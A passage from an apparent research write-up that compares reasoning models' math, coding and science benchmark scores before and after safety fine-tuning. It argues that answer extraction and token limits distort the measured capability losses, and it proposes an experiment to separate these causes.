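| R1-7B, MATH-500 | 83.4 | 90.2 | – | 92.8 |
| R1-7B, LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | – | – | 39.8 |
| R1-7B, HumanEval | 39.0 | – | – | 89.6 |
| R1-8B, GSM8K | 74.1 | 87.7 | 88.4 | – |
| R1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 47.5 | – | – |
| R1-8B, HumanEval | 45.1 | – | 81.7 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | – | 85.3 | 95.5 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | – | 94.2 | 97.0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | – | 50.7 | 58.8 | – |

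The 10-point gap for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K probably comes from how the software extracted the answers. Lee and colleagues told the model to end its response with "The final answer is" followed by the answer, so the software could have marked a correct solution wrong if it ended another way. In their tests, the 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 models all scored between 84% and 86% on GSM8K but between 89% and 94% on MATH-500, and it would be strange for an 8B model to do worse on grade-school problems than on competition mathematics.

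Training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score to 93.0%, close to the 94.0% that the OPSA team measured after its own SafeChain training. The training may have changed how the model ended its answers more than its ability to calculate.

Qwen3-8B's average score rose 2.5 points with STAR-1, entirely because of gains on GSM8K and GPQA. Its AIME and MATH-500 scores fell slightly. If the OPSA paper's starting scores for GSM8K and GPQA are used instead, the gain becomes a 2.1-point loss, and SafeChain's 2.6-point gain becomes a 2.0-point loss. Mixing scores from two papers doesn't give a valid estimate, but it shows that the apparent gains depend on two doubtful starting scores. SafeChain lowered the average scores of all five other Qwen3 models in the ThinkSafe paper, with drops of 3.5 points at 14B and 2.9 at 32B.

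Other teams' results support the suspicion that the SafeChain paper measured its largest gains against baseline scores that were too low. Even after SafeChain training, R1-7B scored 63.4% on HumanEval, below the 89.6% that Sun and colleagues measured for the original model. R1-8B scored 43.3% on AIME after training, below the 47.5% that Lee's team measured for the original.

The scores differ most for a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Xie and colleagues report that it scored 19.2% on MATH-500. Its developer, Alibaba, published a score of 75.5% on MATH, the larger test that MATH-500's problems come from. Mou and colleagues measured 71.2% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B.

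A mismatch between the model's answer format and the evaluation software is a more plausible cause of the low score than the alternatives. The 5,000-token limit is an unlikely cause because chat models write short solutions, and weak mathematical ability can't explain the score. In the same tests, the model scored 57.4% on MMLU-Pro but 23.7% on GPQA, slightly below chance.

s1.1-7B scored 81.4% on MATH-500 with this software, so the problem did not affect every model equally. If safety fine-tuning makes a reasoning model answer more like a chat model, the software might miss its correct answers too. That could account for part of the fall to 10.2% after DirectRefusal, in addition to refusals.

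### How scoring can hide or exaggerate a loss

Suppose a model can solve a share a of the problems, and the test counts a share r of those correct solutions. A solution goes uncounted if it exceeds the token limit or if the software can't find the answer. Then

measured loss = a₀r₀ − a₁r₁

where 0 marks the values before safety fine-tuning and 1 the values after it. In the examples below, the true accuracy always falls from 90% to 84%, a loss of 6 points.

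| Situation | Counted before | Counted after | Measured accuracy | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test counts every correct solution | 100% | 100% | 90.0 → 84.0 | −6.0 |
| Tight token limit, same trace length | 60% | 60% | 54.0 → 50.4 | −3.6 |
| Tight token limit, shorter traces after training | 60% | 70% | 54.0 → 58.8 | +4.8 |
| Tight token limit, longer traces after training | 60% | 50% | 54.0 → 42.0 | −12.0 |

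Using the same settings before and after training is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair, because training can change how much of the model's correct work the test counts. Averaging eight answers per question doesn't fix this, since the error goes in the same direction each time.

Answer extraction has the same effect as a token limit. If Qwen3-8B's true accuracy on GSM8K was the OPSA paper's 95.5% before SafeChain training and 94.0% after, the test used by Lee's team counted only 89% of the correct solutions before training and 99% after. A true loss of 1.5 points would then have appeared as a gain of 7.7 points.

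Decoding settings can change both a and r. In the SafeChain paper, for example, loops at temperature 0 probably kept some responses from reaching an answer.

Unusable answers probably also account for some of the losses. After full fine-tuning on SafeChain, Qwen3-0.6B scored 17.1% on GPQA in the OPSA paper, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Even if the model was only guessing, nearly a third of its responses must have contained no usable answer. It had scored 25.0% before training, so the 8-point drop is weak evidence that it lost scientific knowledge.

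### Differences that remain unexplained

Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues came closest to running the same experiment. Both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same recipe.

| Test | Huang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 → 13.3 | 26.7 → 20.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.6 → 35.4 | 60.1 → 35.4 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 → 48.8 | 92.6 → 74.4 |
| Average of the three | 63.4 → 32.5 | 59.8 → 43.3 |
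| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 60.4 → 0.8 | 59.5 → 0.5 |

The two papers report nearly identical safety results and GPQA scores. On MATH-500, however, the number of problems their trained models solve differs by 128 out of 500, far more than chance variation in the answers could explain. As a result, the average loss over the same three tests is 30.9 points in one paper and 16.5 in the other.

Answer extraction could be the cause, since multiple-choice answers are easier for software to read than mathematical expressions. But the two starting scores on MATH-500 are only a point apart, so an extraction problem would have to affect mainly the trained model. Alternatively, repeated training runs may produce models that refuse mathematics problems at very different rates. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

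The SafeChain paper reports that R1-8B scored 45.1% on HumanEval and 28.3% on MBPP. The OPSA team followed the same coding procedure but measured 81.7% and 61.1%. A different software version or prompt format might explain the difference.

Token limits also don't explain the gap for Qwen3-8B. The OPSA paper gives a limit of 4,096 tokens for mathematics, while Lee and colleagues allowed 32,768. A lower limit should reduce accuracy, yet the OPSA team's scores were higher. Their 97.0% on MATH-500 is surprisingly high for a reasoning model limited to 4,096 tokens, so the actual limit may have been higher than the one in the appendix.

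### An experiment to separate the causes

As a first check that requires no training, researchers could run the original Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with each paper's prompts and software, then read the responses that one scorer marks correct and the other marks incorrect. They could do the same with the ThinkSafe models, which Lee and colleagues have released.

To separate the effect of the starting model from that of the training method, a team could fine-tune R1-7B and s1.1-7B on STAR-1 with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, each at learning rates of 1e-5 and 5e-5. The team would then repeat this with a second dataset of harmless prompts, whose responses would also be generated by DeepSeek-R1 and be similar in length to STAR-1's. That makes 16 combinations, or 48 runs if each is run three times to measure how much the results vary. Testing the models would probably take more computing time than training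 them, since each run uses only about a thousand examples.

The team would save every response, with a limit of 32,768 tokens each. It could then cut the saved responses to 4,096 and 5,000 tokens to test shorter limits, and score the same responses with a strict program and a more flexible one. For each wrong answer, it would record whether the model refused, ran out of tokens, gave an unreadable answer or made a mistake in its reasoning.

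It should also save the model after each epoch and compare versions with similar harmful-answer rates. Otherwise LoRA could look better simply because the model had learned less about safety.

If s1.1-7B lost much more accuracy than R1-7B under every recipe, the starting model would be the main cause. If both models lost accuracy mainly at a learning rate of 5e-5, the learning rate would be the main cause. If the loss shrank with a longer limit or a more flexible scorer, part of it would be measurement error. If the harmless examples reduced accuracy as much as STAR-1 did, the loss would come from fine-tuning on another model's text, whether or not that text taught the model to refuse.
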